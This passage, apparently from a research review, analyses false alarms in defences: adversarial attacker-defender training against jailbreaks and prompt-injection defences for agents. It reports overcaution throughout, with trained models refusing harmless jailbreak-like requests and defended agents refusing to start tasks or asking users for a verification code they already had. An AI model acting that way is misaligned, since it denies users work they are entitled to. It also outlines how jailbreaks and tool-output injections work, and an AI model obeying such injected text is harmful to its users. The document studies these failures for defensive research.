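or an alarm about 0.14% of the time. Over 10,000 quiet decisions, the entropy bonus leads to about 1,200 false alarms and the KL penalty to about 14. The difference matters even more when one false alarm can ruin a long task. If a task takes 20 independent steps, the first policy raises at least one false alarm in 92% of tasks and the second in 2.7%.

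However, the low reference rate also makes the policy less likely to respond to real threats. When raising the alarm is better than silence by 5 units, the policy with the entropy bonus raises it 99.3% of the time, but the policy with the KL penalty raises it only 60% of the time. At α = 1, the second policy is more likely than not to raise the alarm only if the advantage exceeds 4.6. The penalty also preserves the reference policy's faults. If the reference policy raised the alarm 30% of the time, the false alarm rate in the quiet example would be 5.5%.

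### Deciding when to intervene

Real intrusions unfold over time, and the defender can wait for more evidence. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender decides at each step whether to keep watching or to stop and act. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2025) brings together several papers on the subject. A 2022 paper by Hammar and Stadler treats intrusion prevention as optimal stopping, and *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) considers attackers who adapt to the defence.

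The difference matters because an adaptive attacker can change how strongly an alert indicates an intrusion. Suppose an intrusion is under way 1% of the time, and an alert is five times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation. One alert raises the probability of an intrusion to 4.8%, and two raise it to 20%. Under the payoffs of the inspection game, the defender should act after the second. If the attacker learns to work more quietly, so that alerts are only twice as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation, two alerts raise the probability to just 3.9%. A defender who keeps the old rule has as many false alarms as before and catches fewer intrusions. Acting would be justified again after four alerts, but waiting for them gives the attacker more time.

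### Training a chatbot against an attacker

A chatbot is less useful when it refuses too often. Users can sometimes get round a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request, which is known as a jailbreak. A model that has learned to resist jailbreaks may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

Several groups have trained an attacker model to write such prompts while a defender model learns to answer them. In Self-RedTeam, which Jaques (2025) describes in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, one model plays both roles. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two models and trains them in turn. AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), trains two models at the same time.

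All three methods start from a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The attacker disguises the harmful ones as innocent and rewrites the harmless ones to look dangerous. The defender loses if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. In AdvGame, the attacker is rewarded when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker's reward is not simply the negative of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish.

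The equilibrium guarantees of these methods mainly concern harmful answers. Wen and colleagues assume that for every prompt the defender has a fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least zero. A best response gives probability only to the answers with the highest reward, so every answer the defender might give in equilibrium also earns at least zero and so counts as safe under their definition. Unlike the defender in the inspection game, this defender doesn't need to be unpredictable, because it sees the prompt before it answers.

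In the training rewards that Paulus and colleagues use, however, refusing a harmless request earns 0.5 and so counts as safe. Answering earns 1.5, so a defender in exact equilibrium would answer, but only if it could recognise the request as harmless. They point out that the defender has to infer this from the prompt.

The reward also determines how readily the defender should refuse. In *MAGIC*, refusing a harmless request earns 1 point less than answering it, while giving a harmful answer earns 3 points less than refusing. A defender that maximised this reward would refuse whenever the chance of harm was above 25%. GRPO, the training algorithm, reduces the difference between the two penalties because it rescales the rewards for each prompt to the same spread.

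The proportion of harmful requests in training also matters. Half of the training requests in *MAGIC* are harmful. Suppose a certain style of wording is twice as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. In training, 67% of requests in this style are harmful, so refusing them is right. If only 1% of users' requests are harmful, only about 2% of their requests in this style are, and a policy that still refuses them is over-triggering.

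### How often the trained models refuse

Jaques reports that Self-RedTeam cut harmful outputs by up to 95% across several benchmarks, with only 5% more refusals. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the original model gives a harmful answer to 20 of them. Cutting these by 95% prevents 19 harmful answers. If refusals of harmless requests rise by five percentage points, the model also refuses 495 more harmless requests, or about 26 for each harmful answer it prevents. This could still be worthwhile if the answers are dangerous enough. In practice, the model would probably refuse fewer harmless requests than this, since tests of over-refusal use requests that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones.

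Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame and Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests disguised as innocent ones and harmless requests written like jailbreaks. The table includes two of AdvGame's versions, which differ in their training loss.

| Model and training | Jailbreak-like harmless requests answered | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 100.0% | 69.6% |
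| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 98.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen, AdvGame (preference loss) | 94.4% | 8.5% |
| Llama, original | 98.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 72.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama, AdvGame (preference loss) | 69.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama, AdvGame (GRPO) | 45.6% | 1.5% |

The Qwen models became much safer with modest drawbacks, while the Llama models refused more than a quarter of these harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to write a wide enough range of harmless prompts that look harmful. Both methods did worse on Llama, which supports this explanation, although other differences between the models could have the same effect.

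The result was different on a second test, XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. The Llama model trained with AdvGame's preference loss answered 88.0% of these requests, up from 84.4% for the original model. A developer who used only this test would have concluded that training had made the model less prone to needless refusals.

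The figure for Self-RedTeam on Llama is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues took their figure of 93.6% for jailbreak-like harmless requests from the original paper, but Paulus and colleagues got 72.8% when they trained the model themselves with the published code. Both groups tested the released models for Qwen, and their figures were 98.0% and 98.4%. Different judges may explain part of the gap on Llama, but how often the model refuses may also vary a lot between training runs. Developers should therefore not expect every run to increase refusals by only 5%.

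### What happens without the opponent

Wen and colleagues tested what the attacker contributes by removing or changing it. In one version, the defender trained on harmful and harmless requests that no attacker had rewritten. In another, it faced a fixed attacker that had already learned to write jailbreaks from examples. In a third, the attacker kept learning but had not first been trained on those examples. The table gives results for Qwen and then Llama.

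| Training | Jailbreak-like harmless requests answered | XSTest requests answered | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.2% / 99.2% | 94.0% / 90.8% | 70.1% / 65.9% |
| No attacker | 49.6% / 51.2% | 99.6% / 96.4% | 2.4% / 7.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 91.6% / 68.0% | 81.2% / 74.4% | 12.7% / 2.8% |
| Learning attacker, unprepared | 87.6% / 84.0% | 88.8% / 87.6% | 8.0% / 4.1% |
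| Learning attacker, prepared | 96.8% / 95.6% | 94.5% / 96.4% | 19.8% / 28.1% |

Without an attacker, both models refused about half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, although they answered nearly all the XSTest requests. The jailbreak-like set has 250 requests, so random selection can't explain a gap of more than 44 percentage points. Wen and colleagues conclude that a defender that has never seen harmless requests of this kind learns to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

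This is a problem of coverage, like the one that probably caused KataGo's losses. The attacker seems to help mainly by supplying harmless prompts that would otherwise be missing from the defender's training. A large enough fixed collection of such prompts might also help, and Paulus and colleagues mention this as a known remedy when the attacker is weak. The fixed attacker produced most of the improvement for Qwen, but much less of it for Llama.

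The full method also let more jailbreaks through than training without an attacker, so part of the improvement comes from a defender that refuses less often overall. If a harmful answer is three times as bad as a needless refusal, as in the reward, the full method does better on jailbreak-like requests when the harmful share is below about 47% for Qwen or 42% for Llama. If most such requests are malicious, the defender that refuses half of the harmless ones may be preferable.

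For Llama, the large gaps between versions are more certain than the exact figures. In the main results, the full method lets through 14.7% of jailbreaks instead of 28.1%.

Paulus and colleagues also compared an attacker that kept learning with a fixed one that had learned only to write in the right format. On Qwen, the rate of successful jailbreaks was 8.5% with the learning attacker and 16.6% with the fixed one. They didn't report how the fixed attacker affected refusals of harmless requests, so only Wen and colleagues' comparison shows how the opponent affects over-triggering.

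### The untested role of the regulariser

Neither Wen et al. nor Paulus et al. tested whether a KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes how often a model refuses needlessly. Wen et al. set the KL penalty's weight to zero, as is common in reasoning training, and Paulus et al. set it to 0.1 in every version of AdvGame. Comparing the two methods wouldn't isolate the penalty's effect, because they also differ in their rewards, judges and how they prepare the attacker.

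There seems to be no published study that compares over-triggering across at least four versions of the same training: with both an attacker and a KL penalty, with each alone, and with neither. *MAGIC* comes closest, with a run that had neither and produced models that refused far too often. But no run used the penalty without the attacker, so the result can't show whether the penalty would have helped.

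The penalty might help, because the original models answered about 99% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and would make a good reference. But training programs calculate the penalty on the training prompts. If none of these look like jailbreaks, the penalty doesn't directly preserve the model's behaviour on prompts that do.

The penalty's weight also matters. In AdvGame, the ideal defender multiplies the reference model's odds of one response over another by exp(R/0.1), where R is the difference in their rewards. If the reference model refuses some ambiguous kind of prompt 1% of the time, and refusing has a reward advantage of 1, the ideal defender would refuse such prompts 99.6% of the time. A penalty this weak mainly slows the change and keeps the text readable, which is the purpose Paulus and colleagues give for it.

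### Agents that refuse to start

Needless refusals do more damage when a model acts as an agent, using tools such as email or a banking system over many steps. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads (prompt injection). Developers train models to ignore these instructions, usually on fixed pairs of attacks and harmless examples.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. StruQ trains the model to use markers in the text to separate instructions from data, while SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. The table also covers a second test, with 61 harmless technical texts and 289 attacks written to avoid obvious keywords.

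| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless texts refused | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| Mistral, original | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% | 18.0% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% | 6.6% |

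The agent takes its first action before reading any tool output, so hidden instructions could not have caused the failures at this step. All of these failures were refusals with SecAlign, while most with StruQ were badly formatted actions, which indicate a loss of skill rather than over-triggering. Agents could retry after a failure, up to a limit of ten steps. The Llama agent with StruQ usually recovered this way, but the Mistral agent with SecAlign ran out of steps on 99% of tasks. Li and Zhao also added harmless phrases resembling attacks to 30% of tool outputs at random, so the completion figures partly reflect the effect of those phrases.

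Both defences on Llama, and SecAlign on Mistral, led the models to refuse fewer attacks and more harmless texts. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused more of both, so these models had become worse at telling the two apart, and adjusting how readily they refuse wouldn't fix that. Li and Zhao blame training that teaches models to react to surface features such as the word "bypass". Some of the attacks were direct requests for harmful content, which defences against prompt injection aren't mainly designed to stop, so the drop in refused attacks may overstate how badly these defences handle prompt injection.

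SecAlign's failures also show that a KL term doesn't reliably prevent over-triggering, since its training method, direct preference optimisation, derives from an objective with a KL penalty towards a reference model. Li and Zhao didn't vary the strength of this penalty or train against an adaptive attacker, so their results don't show whether either change would help.

The damage can be avoided. Meta's own version of SecAlign, on a newer Llama model, produced a valid first action in 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6% of them. Its reported rate of needless refusals is 0.2%, but that can't come from the same 61 texts, where a single refusal would be 1.6%, so the task results are better evidence for this version than the refusal rate is.

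*RAISED* (2026) describes a subtler failure. An agent had to change a password, and one of its tools returned the verification code it needed. The original model used the code and finished the task, but the defended model asked the user for the code, even though the user had told it to complete the whole task. The paper attributes this to training that penalises following malicious instructions in tool outputs but gives little reward for acting on legitimate ones. A model trained with the paper's own method, based on self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs), completed this and similar tasks that other defences left unfinished. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

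A separate filter can raise false alarms as badly as a trained model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a defence called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that already resisted more than 90% of a standard set of injection attacks. PIGuard stopped the rest, but the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the standard attacks had with no defence.
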